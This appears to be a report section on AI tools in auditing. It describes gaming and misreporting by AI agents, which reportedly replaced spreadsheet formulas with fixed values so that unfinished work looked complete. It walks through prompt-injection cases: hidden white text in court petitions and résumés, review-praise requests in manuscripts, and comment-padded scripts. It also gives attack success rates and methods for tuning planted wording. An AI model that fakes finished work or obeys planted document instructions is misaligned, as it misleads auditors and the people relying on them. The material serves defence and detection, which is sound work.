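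The same choices arise in a ledger search. This short program applies the two-flag rule from the AuditCopilot test, with each flag stored as 1 or 0:

```python
entries = entries.dropna(subset=["account"])
flags = entries[["late", "weekend", "after_hours", "top_amount", "high_cash"]]
selected = entries[flags.sum(axis=1) >= 2]
```

The last line selects entries with at least two flags. The first line removes every entry that has no account number, even though a missing account number is one of the marks of fraud on the PCAOB staff's list. A model might add such a line to tidy the data, and the program would run without an error message. A reviewer who reads the code can find the mistake, correct it and run the search again.

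| | A live answer for each entry | A saved program |
|---|---|---|
| What the file needs | The prompt, data and full answer for every entry | The program, the ledger file and the software versions |
| What a reviewer can check | A sample of the answers | The logic applied to every entry |
| Running it again | Verdicts may change | The list normally stays the same |
| Reason for a flag | The model's explanation, which may not reflect how it reached the verdict | The rule and the values that met it |
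| Written descriptions | The model can interpret unfamiliar wording | The program finds only the words or patterns it lists |

The saved program is usually the better choice for a rule that depends on dates, amounts and accounts. The audit file should also include the request that produced the program, any changes the auditor made, and the reviewer's tests. Those tests could use a copy of the ledger with a few planted entries, including one with no account number.

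The reviewer should also check that the program calculates its results. *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial work, reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often replaced spreadsheet formulas with fixed values. The finished work looked complete, but nobody could update it.

### What a saved program does not fix

A saved program repeats its mistakes every time it runs, and adding more rules does not always help. With 15 rules, Panda's own checking program found about half of the errors and raised no false alarms. With 30 rules, it found every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because it relied on the same assumption about missing rows as the language models.

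Saving one program also leaves no record of the others the model might have written. Asking for new programs until one returns a short list creates the same bias as repeating a prompt. Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs, with models from at least two providers. An audit team could compare the resulting programs, find the step where they differ, and record which option it chose and why.

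Reviewing the final report is a weak substitute for this comparison. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that conclusions still varied widely after an AI reviewer removed analyses with clearly flawed methods.

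Even a saved program may give different results when rerun if it trains a neural network. When a second analyst reran Gronewald and colleagues' tests on another machine, the conventional detectors gave the same results in every comparison, but the share of one anomaly type found by the three neural networks changed by up to ten percentage points. The audit file should therefore include the list of selected entries as well as the program.

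Some searches still need a language model, such as judging whether a description fits the account. The team can run the model once on the descriptions, save each answer beside its entry, and have the program use the saved answers. *FinVerify* (2026) divides the work of checking financial claims in a similar way: a model organises the evidence and fixed code tests it. On one set of claims, 76.7% of those accepted by this method were correct, compared with 56.4% when a language model did the judging by itself. Saved answers make the search repeatable, but the team still has to test a sample of them, including descriptions the model marked as normal.

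## Court petitions with hidden instructions for an AI tool

The errors described so far were accidental, but a person who supplies a document may also try to cause errors deliberately. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States penalised people for putting hidden instructions in their filings.

### The petition in Parauapebas

The Brazilian case began as an ordinary employment dispute in Parauapebas, a city in the northern state of Pará. A worker said he had worked off the books for three years and claimed R$842,500.87. His two lawyers filed a petition containing a line of white text on a white background. It was an instruction for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever its user had asked it to do.

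The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges in Brazil's labour courts draft decisions. The regional labour court that developed Galileu described the incident in a statement, which AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces in English. According to the statement, Galileu detected the hidden passage, showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details, and did not process the inserted text or give an opinion on the lawyers' conduct. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, examined the passage himself before taking any action.

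The account most favourable to Galileu comes from the court that built it. Other accounts attribute more of the discovery to people. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that a court clerk revealed the text by changing the font colour, and Sagin writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the court noticed anomalies while analysing the petition. All three accounts could be true if Galileu's alert came first and a person then changed the colour to read the text.

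On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (US$16,500). This was half the legal maximum, and the money goes to the federal government. He also reported the lawyers to the bar association and to the regional court's disciplinary office.

Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of a state bar association, quotes the judge's reasoning. The judge found that the offence was complete once the petition containing the command reached the court, whether or not the command changed any tool's output, although he took the lack of actual harm into account when he set the fine. He held the lawyers responsible and not their client, because only lawyers draft petitions and the client had no control over the wording. Brazilian procedural law normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge decided that this protection covers only legitimate advocacy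 and not sabotage of the judicial system.

Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* quotes the ruling as finding that the lawyers were targeting any AI system used by the opposing party or the court. The instruction fits the opposing party better, since the defendant is the one who contests a petition. But this defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing, so there was no defence for the instruction to weaken. The worker won part of his claim. None of these accounts mentions an appeal.

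Similar cases followed in Brazil. In June, an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 against a lawyer suspected of manipulating AI, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). In July, a labour court in Bahia fined a lawyer after Galileu detected another hidden prompt, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). By October the practice had reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 in a case about the attacks of 8 January 2023, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026). All of these attempts were detected, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed.

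### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. In July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against a party that has failed to do something the rules require. In white, three-point type, he included instructions for any AI model to agree with the filing and to support granting a request that the court's clerk had already denied. The law firm Alston & Bird describes this as an attempt to make the court's AI tools accept arguments that the court had rejected.

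Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. found the hidden text without detection software when he noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the court does not use AI, so the instructions probably had no chance of working there.

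*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that the judge issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why the court should not penalise them. On 6 August the judge withdrew Elliott's right to file documents electronically but still allowed filing on paper. Elliott can therefore still use the court but can no longer hide instructions in white text, because white text disappears when a page is printed and scanned.

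The judge compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts a judge privately about a case. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* explains that in both cases the other side cannot see the message, assess it or reply to it. The judge treated the secrecy as the offence, so it made no difference whether a model had read or obeyed the text. He said he welcomed the use of AI in preparing filings.

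The comparison also applies to audits, except that the hidden message bypasses the auditor instead of the opposing party. The auditor is responsible for a conclusion that someone else has secretly tried to influence.

### Motive and opportunity in an audit

Some people who supply evidence for an audit would benefit from a wrong answer. A manager who approved the £18,400 invoice alone may want the missing approval to go unreported, and so may a supplier who charged for goods it never delivered. A few might want a false finding instead, such as an employee who hopes to get a colleague investigated.

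A person can try hiding instructions in a document without knowing much about the tool that will read it. Zeller writes that the Brazilian lawyers knew the courts used AI. Elliott seems to have guessed that his court did, probably wrongly, but the attempt took him almost no effort. A company under audit often knows more than either. Its staff upload the documents, answer the auditor's questions and see which invoices the auditor asks about. Over several years, a dishonest manager could learn which documents the auditor rarely queries.

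Suppliers may also have less to lose than lawyers, who risk their careers when they deceive a court. Bush and Gray point out that the professional rules for lawyers do not restrain a business that plants text in a document for a counterparty's AI tool to read. Laws against fraud may still apply, but someone would first have to find the text and prove who put it there.

That proof was fairly easy in Parauapebas, because two named lawyers had signed the petition. An invoice might pass through the supplier's billing software, two managers and a bookkeeper before it reaches the auditor, and any of them could have changed the file. An auditor who finds hidden text therefore needs the file exactly as it arrived and a record of who sent it and when. The text may also be harmless. Scanned documents, for example, often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable.

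Four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling, Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the country's courts, issued *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026). It recommends that courts keep suspicious text away from the model but preserve it as evidence rather than silently discard it. The system should save the passage, note the document and page, record the technical reason for separating it, and let a person review it.

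This advice suits audits because a planted instruction is evidence. If a supplier tried to influence the review of one invoice, the auditor has reason to look harder at its other invoices. A tool that drops the text without an alert keeps it from affecting the review of that invoice but leaves the auditor unaware of a possible fraud. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes a legal tool that reads documents only through optical character recognition, so invisible text never reaches the model. An audit firm that chose this design would still need a separate check to detect the hidden text.

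The Council also warns that a summary can seem impartial even when a hidden instruction has affected it. Someone who reviews only the summary would have little chance of noticing. The Council therefore considers human review effective only when the reviewer also has the logs, sources and any suspicious passages. It expects review without them to become a formality when there are many documents.

### An audit has no opposing party

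An important weakness in the comparison with courts is that an audit usually has no equivalent of the opposing party, who has a reason to read a filing closely and complain about anything improper. If a model passes an invoice, a person might never open the file.

Even so, the opposing party did not find the text in either case. The Brazilian defendant never took part, and in Connecticut the judge noticed the white space himself. The text was probably easier to detect because a petition or motion is central to a case and a judge has to deal with it individually. An auditor with 6,000 invoices cannot give each one the same attention, and a blank area on an invoice would rarely look odd.

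Evidence that the parties exchange during a lawsuit is a closer match to the documents reviewed in an audit. According to Thomson Reuters, Judge Scott Schlegel has warned that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could contain hidden instructions for the other side's AI tool. As in an audit, the reader receives a large amount of material from someone with an interest in the result, and may rely on a model to select what to examine closely.

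Auditors have some protections that a judge may lack. They can compare an invoice with bank payments and delivery records, or ask the second manager directly, and text hidden in the invoice cannot change that evidence. If they also have someone check the original pages of a random sample of the invoices that the model passed, that reviewer will see any missing approval even without noticing the hidden text. An auditor cannot fine anyone, but can extend the testing, report the matter to the board and place less trust in other documents from the same source.

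### Hidden text in résumés

Court cases show that people try this, but not how often they do. The best evidence on frequency comes from recruitment, where software may screen applicants' documents before any person reads them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered 17 months. The other 113,405 came from employers' own recruitment systems and covered six and a half years.

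The researchers used software to find text that a person would not see on the page and to assess whether someone had hidden it deliberately. It flagged about 1% of the résumés, or roughly 2,000. When the researchers checked a small set by hand, a high proportion of the flags were correct. The real total could be higher because the software may have missed some.

More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills, invented work experience and similar claims, with no instruction to a model. Such claims can influence even simple software that searches for keywords. Fewer than about 200 of the résumés, or roughly one in a thousand, contained an explicit instruction, so the 1% figure is a poor measure of how often applicants try to instruct a model.

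The share of résumés with hidden text rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year. The number of résumés with hidden text still grew because applicants sent more résumés.

Invented facts may also work better than instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026) attributes this finding to a study of about 200,000 résumés and explains that many recruitment systems sort a résumé into fields, such as skills and employers, before scoring it. An invented skill fits into one of those fields, but an instruction may not fit into any of them and may never reach the scoring model.

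An invoice tool that extracts the amount and the approvers works in much the same way. Suppose the £18,400 invoice contained a second approver's name in invisible type. The tool could list two approvers and report no exception without having followed any instruction. A filter for commands would miss the name, and telling the model to treat the document only as data would not help, because the false name is data. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text could reveal both invented facts and hidden instructions. Asking the second manager whether they approved the invoice could also reveal the false approval.

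The résumé figures should not be used as an estimate for invoices, because a supplier caught hiding text could lose a customer and face prosecution, while an applicant caught adding hidden skills may lose only one job opportunity. The figures do show why sampling is a poor way to look for hidden text. Even if 1% of a company's invoices contained hidden text, a random sample of 60 would miss them all about 55% of the time, so software that checks every file would be more useful.

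None of these cases arose in an audit. They also do not show that planted text changes a model's conclusions, since Galileu blocked the text, the Connecticut court apparently had no AI tool, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often hidden text appeared, not how often it worked. Cases in audits could be harder to discover, because courts publish their rulings while audit files are confidential, and a firm that found a planted instruction might deal with it privately. A lack of published cases would therefore be only weak evidence that planted instructions do not occur in audits.

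## Tests of how far planted text changes a model's judgement

Planted text can make a model miss a problem, but too much of it can make the model more likely to flag one. Cloudflare, an internet company that runs customers' programs on its servers, measured both effects after customers tried to fool its detection systems this way. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March its threat researchers found scripts (small programs) padded with thousands of lines of comments in several languages. The comments were addressed to AI readers and stated that the code was safe. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so they served only to influence whoever or whatever reviewed the script.

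The researchers then took 100 scripts they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive and scattered similar notes through them, from a single comment to more than 1,000. They sent the scripts, with and without the notes, to seven models in 18,400 requests. Cloudflare does not name the models, but describes three as flagship systems and four as faster and cheaper.

In audit terms, every script was an exception, and a model that called one harmless left that exception hidden. The test included no harmless scripts, so it could not measure false findings.

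One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without comments but only 67% with as few as 20 comments. Another cheap model missed more scripts at every amount of planted text. With 1,000 comments, a third cheap model labelled 91% of the scripts malicious because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. Small amounts of planted text hardly changed one flagship model's detection rate, which rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000 comments.

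This extra suspicion improved the results only because every script was harmful. A model that flagged any file containing notes to an AI would have scored 100%, but it would also have wrongly flagged a harmless script with clumsy documentation. The language of the notes also affected detection. Russian notes raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points. An auditor would not want a supplier's language to affect the verdict on its invoices.

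Cloudflare concludes that planted notes work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The models detected an average of 53% of scripts in that group, compared with 67% of scripts without notes and 99% of those in which notes made up more than a quarter of the file. But these groups also differed in file size, because 20 comments make up a smaller share of a larger file. The models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, whether or not they contained notes. File size may therefore largely explain the low detection rate in the under-1% group. In one size group, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points. The fall from 90% to 67% is better evidence that the notes can work, because it compares one model's results on the same set of scripts.

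At 1,000 comments, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. An audit tool should send an item to a person when this happens, because treating the missing label as "no exception" would hide any exception in the item.

Cloudflare was studying its own product area, since it hosts the scripts, runs the detection system and sells security services. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same models without knowing which ones Cloudflare used.

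### Simple sums in PDF files

In 2025, planted text could change models' answers to even very simple questions. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put sums such as 1 + 2 into PDF files as multiple-choice or true-false questions. They made three versions of each file: one with no planted text, one with a visible instruction to give a particular answer, and one with the same instruction hidden. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025.

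All six models answered the one multiple-choice question correctly when the file contained no instruction. The planted text dictated five different wrong answers across the trials, and the table shows how many of them each model gave.

| Model | Invisible text | Visible text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
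| o3 | 0 | 0 |

Visible text misled more models than invisible text did, possibly because some services never passed the invisible text to the model. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found that whether such text gets through depends mainly on the software that reads the PDF. A zero in the first column may therefore be due to the PDF reader, and the same model could behave differently in another product.

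A test file with two true-false statements, one a correct sum and the other an incorrect sum, shows the direction of the errors. GPT-4o rejected the correct sum when invisible text instructed it to, which corresponds to a false finding in an audit. It also accepted the incorrect sum when instructed to, which corresponds to a hidden exception. Visible text made DeepSeek-V3 reject the correct sum, but the model still rejected the incorrect sum when the text instructed it to accept both.

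The test was very small, with one published answer for each combination, and newer models have since replaced all six. Some mistakes also had causes other than planted text. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a true-false question wrong even when the file contained none.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a newer case in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, received an algebra quiz with five printed questions. One version also contained a sixth question that a reader could not see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still answered the sixth question correctly. Here, someone other than the user added to the assistants' task, rather than causing a false finding or hiding an exception.

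### Hidden requests for praise

Researchers have a motive to plant text aimed at the reviewers who decide whether to publish their work. In July 2025, after a report in *Nikkei Asia*, Lin found 18 manuscripts on a public preprint server with hidden text addressed to AI reviewers (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2026). Most of the passages asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept the paper. Three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

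Some authors defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this explanation because a neutral request would catch those reviewers just as well, and the requests in these manuscripts all favoured the author. The count of 18 manuscripts is a minimum, since authors could hide text in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

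In Lin's small test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. An auditor might therefore ask the model to look for missing approvals instead of asking whether an invoice is in order. The test does not show that such wording always works, and a model told to find faults may also invent some, so a firm should test the wording on clean documents too.

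Lin also cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions. The figure comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), in which Rao, Kumar and colleagues hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers using AI. It is the share of AI-written reviews that included a fake citation the researchers had asked for, so it does not measure how often hidden instructions change a verdict.

ICML, a machine-learning conference, used a similar trap in 2026. In every submitted paper, the organisers hid a request that the review include two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that most of the leading models they tested shortly before the deadline complied more than 80% of the time. The trap caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. A model may add a harmless phrase more readily than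 it changes a judgement, so the 80% figure does not measure how often planted text would make a model hide an audit exception.

### Scores from models released in 2026

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, once as submitted and once with a hidden request for a positive review. They then looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. In the table, each range gives the lowest and highest result among the three conferences. The first four models date from 2026.

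| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more | Fewer criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% | 30–34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8–22% | 0% | 33–38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% | 31–50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36–78% | 25–68% | 26–36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 9–13% | 0–8% | 38–41% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 26–96% | 26–94% | 21–36% |

Raising a weak paper's score is similar to hiding an exception in an audit. Li and colleagues did not test text that asked for a bad review, so their study provides no evidence about false findings.

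Planted text could still sway recently released models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, raised its score for about three quarters of the papers, while GPT-5.4, released in March, did so for about one in ten. Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect, because each model reviewed each version only once, and a second review of an unchanged paper could also have given a higher score by chance.

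The last column has the same problem to a greater degree. Even if the planted text did nothing, two reviews of the same paper would often contain different numbers of criticisms, and the second would have fewer in up to half of the cases. Li and colleagues interpret the column as evidence that planted text softens criticism, but it doesn't show this on its own. They would need to compare these figures with the share of reviews that became more critical, or with the results of reviewing the unchanged paper twice.

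Some models gave weak papers high scores even without planted text. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, gave a score of 8 or higher to more than 93% of the original papers at each conference, although the conferences had rejected many of the papers in the sample. This left little room for a hidden request to raise the scores.

### Position, amount and form of the answer

Li and colleagues also varied the wording, position and repetition of the planted text for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, on papers from a single conference. The wording made the largest difference. Placing the text at the end raised the score for 91% of the papers, a larger share than placing it at the top, a quarter of the way through or in the middle. Repeating the text up to nine times did not consistently help. This fits Cloudflare's result, in which a few comments were enough to mislead one model and a thousand aroused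 suspicion. A firm that tests its own tool should therefore try several positions and include short passages, because a test with one long block at the top could make the tool look safer than it is.

The user's request also affects the result, as Lin's test suggests. Guo and colleagues added a warning to the request that told the model to ignore instructions in the file that would lead to a wrong answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then answered the single questions correctly every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed visible planted text on a true-false question. A warning is easy to add, but a firm cannot assume it will work on every model.

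The form of the answer affects how easily a person can notice the change. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user gets a normal-looking summary, with no sign that an item is missing, and misses the deadline. This is similar to a hidden exception in an audit.

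If a tool must label every document, a missing label is easy to spot. A wrong label is harder to notice, and an attacker needs to change only one word of the output to produce it. None of these studies compared labels and summaries as separate tasks on the same documents, so it is unclear from them which is easier to manipulate.

In the email scenario, text planted in one message hid another message. If an audit tool puts 50 invoices into one prompt, text planted in one supplier's invoice might similarly affect the verdict on another supplier's invoice, or cause a false finding against a competitor. Sending each invoice in a separate request prevents this, although a later step that summarises all the results could reintroduce the problem.

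### How well current models resist

The email scenario comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Participants knew exactly what action they had to make the model take, saw the conversation beforehand and could try again, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

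Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned successful attacks into a benchmark for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that attackers succeeded against it 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish.

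OpenAI's figures also show that hidden instructions work more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into a chat but 3.77% of those hidden in material it processed for a user. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, describes it as significantly more robust.

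Most of these tests measure whether a model takes a harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger or deleting files. They do not measure false findings or hidden exceptions, so the rates they report may not apply to audits. A request to send private files to an unknown address looks suspicious, but "no exception" is an answer an invoice tool gives thousands of times a day. A safeguard that blocks dangerous actions would be unlikely to stop it.

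The results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI built an AI system called GPT-Red to attack its own models, and reports comparing it with human attackers in a copy of the competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

Anthropic's tests on programming tasks show a similar difference. One automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of its attempts, while a stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 90.93%. Both attackers had trained on the 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage that an outsider would rarely have. Adding a safeguard that checks incoming material for planted instructions reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21%.

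Without that safeguard, the stronger attacker had a success rate of 56.87% in the test of Claude Fable 5.1, but all the successful attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another filter, meant to block dangerous requests about hacking, had redirected about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. An audit firm could also choose a resistant model and still receive some answers from a weaker one, which is another reason to record which model answered each request.

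### When someone chooses the document

A low average success rate can still leave a serious risk when the attacker chooses which document to alter. If planted text changes an audit tool's answer 1% of the time, putting it in each of 6,000 invoices would change about 60 answers. But the manager who was the sole approver of the £18,400 invoice cares about only one answer, and can put the text in just that invoice.

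With a single untested attempt, the manager's chance of success would be 1%. Attackers can improve their chances by practising beforehand. If the manager could use the same model and try 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The manager would then plant the wording that worked. That wording might still fail in the audit, because the firm's prompt, PDF reader and settings would differ from those in the practice runs. But Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker may not need an exact copy of the tool.

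An average also combines easy targets with hard ones. The first automated attacker made 200 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in each of the 40 programming scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 27 of them, and someone who can choose the target would choose one of those. If its 2.68% success rate had applied equally to every scenario, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in nearly all 40.

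Attackers who cannot practise could alter many documents instead. If each altered invoice had a 1% chance of succeeding, 60 of them would give a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. This is riskier for the attacker, because a single discovery could lead the auditor to examine everything from the same source.

Recall measured on ordinary invoices does not show how well a tool resists planted text. A tool can find 98% of the exceptions in an honest test set and still fail on one invoice that somebody prepared to defeat it. A firm should add planted text to some of its test documents and report both how many of them produced a wrong answer at least once and the average error rate across all attempts. These documents should include clean invoices, where a wrong answer would be a false finding, and invoices with known exceptions, where it would be a missed exception. An auditor can still ask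 the managers directly about the most important invoices, such as those for the largest payments.

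## Detecting hidden text in PDF files

Planted text can be hidden from a reader because software draws a PDF page and extracts its text separately. A viewer draws the page by following instructions that set each character's position, size and colour, and it takes the character's shape from a font. A program extracts the text by reading the character codes and looking up the letter or digit each one stands for, often without working out what the page looks like. This separation helps make documents searchable and supports screen readers. But Liu and Ming point out that the PDF standard does not require the page and the extracted text to match.

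They found 25 ways in which the two can differ and grouped them into four general classes. On the £18,400 invoice, these could have the following effects:

- The file contains text that does not show on the page, such as a second approver's name.
- The page shows £18,400, but the file declares that the same characters read "£1,840".
- All the text is visible, but the program extracts it in a different order and puts an approver's name beside the wrong invoice number.
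- The file lacks some information about its fonts, so the program has to guess certain characters and gets them wrong.

A filter that removes invisible text would not correct the false £1,840, because that file contains no invisible text. Differences in order and font decoding also occur in files that nobody has tampered with.

Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services, and between 12 and 21 of the 25 differences misled each one. The number depended on the service as well as the model. For example, 21 differences misled GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's own service, and 17 did through Microsoft's. In 161 of the 169 cases where a difference misled a service at least once, it did so in at least eight of ten runs. Repeating a request would therefore seldom reveal the problem.

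### What a text filter has lost

Many safeguards check a document's text only after extraction, when the extraction tool has usually discarded each character's position, size and colour. If someone has hidden the line "Approved: R. Osei" in an invoice, it looks like an ordinary approval in the extracted text. A filter that receives only this text cannot tell that the line was invisible on the page, which was the best clue that something was wrong.

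The same filter can also raise false alarms about visible text. A company's security policy might quote typical hidden instructions to warn staff about them. Murray (2025) gives his own *PhantomLint* paper as an example, since it visibly prints several such instructions. A filter could correctly identify them as instructions but could not detect that they were visible.

### How PhantomLint compares the two views

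Murray's tool, PhantomLint, looks for instructions that are in the extracted text but not on the page. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into blocks of text and looks for passages similar in meaning to ten stock phrases, such as requests for a positive review.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and makes an image of that area.
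3. It reads the image by optical character recognition (OCR).
4. It reports a hidden instruction if the suspicious words are missing from the OCR result.

The comparison uses a small area because the same words might appear openly elsewhere on the page and conceal the difference. It does not depend on how the text was hidden. Murray made 26 test documents using a range of hiding methods, and the tool detected the instruction in every one.

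He then ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, the machine-learning conference, in 2025. It wrongly flagged three of them because the OCR had failed on very small print or non-English characters. The false alarm rate was therefore about 0.092% per paper. With only three false alarms, the true rate for similar papers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.27%.

The tool also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents known to contain one, and flagged none of six in which the instruction was visible. But Murray had found most of the documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the test provides little evidence of how well the tool detects instructions in unfamiliar wording.

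For an auditor, the main weakness is the first step, the search for suspicious phrases. "Approved: R. Osei" does not resemble an instruction, so PhantomLint would never compare it with the page. A firm could skip that step and compare all the text, but any OCR error could then raise an alarm, and the 0.092% rate would no longer apply. A narrower check that extracts the amount, supplier and approvers from both views and flags any that differ might work better. It would catch the false approval, and the search for suspicious phrases could run alongside it.

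Speed is a smaller problem. PhantomLint took an average of 44 seconds for each of the 119 real documents, many of them short CVs, on a 2021 laptop. At that rate, 6,000 invoices would take about three days on one machine, but a firm could split the work among several.

### CrackedPDFs and the combined detector

Documents with known answers are scarce, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated their own for *CrackedPDFs*. They made 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 base documents, including invoices, memos and forms. Of these files, 9,774 contain hidden instructions. The other 19,548 are clean originals or matched harmless versions of the same documents. Without the matched versions, a detector might learn to recognise traces of the process that made the altered files. The researchers also kept all versions of each document together in either the training set or the test set, so that detectors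 were not tested on documents used in training.

They report the results mainly as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged files that really were altered:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The main detector combines features of the PDF's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 files not used in its training, it flagged 971 of the 973 altered files and 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 971 / 1,049, or 92.6%, and its recall was 99.8%. Its F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, was 0.960.

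| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Combined: structure and text | 0.960 |
| Structure only, two trained models | 0.502 and 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| PromptGuard, text only | 0.390 |
| Word-frequency model, text only | 1.000 |

PromptGuard, a classifier for detecting prompt injection, found only 25% of the altered files. Checking file structure alone was not enough to identify them either, partly because harmless files can also have unusual structures.

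Almost all the false alarms were on the matched harmless versions. The combined detector was right on 95.9% of a subset of altered files and their matched versions, which implies that at least 77 of the 78 false alarms were in that subset. The detector therefore wrongly flagged about 8% of the matched versions and almost none of the clean originals. A firm's false alarm rate would depend heavily on how many of its clients' files are harmless but unusual.

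### Why the perfect score did not count

The word-frequency model made no mistakes, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not accept its result. They had put a fixed marker around each planted passage, along with labels identifying the sample, so they could check that the passage was there. They found that these markers and some stock phrases were among the words the model relied on most. The test files contained the same markers, which a dishonest supplier would not add, so the model could score perfectly without learning to recognise hidden instructions.

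The researchers removed the markers from the text before giving it to the combined detector, and found no trace of them among the features it used. They also retrained the detector with the labels "altered" and "harmless" shuffled at random, and its F1 fell to 0.500. Shuffling labels can expose some faults in a test, but it would not have exposed the markers. Because the markers did accompany the planted text, shuffling would have sharply lowered the word-frequency model's score too.

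If an audit firm's staff create every altered test invoice with the same editing program, or copy the same hidden sentence into each one, a detector may learn to recognise the program or the sentence instead of hidden text in general. The firm should also make harmless invoices with that program, and use different wording for the hidden text in training and testing.

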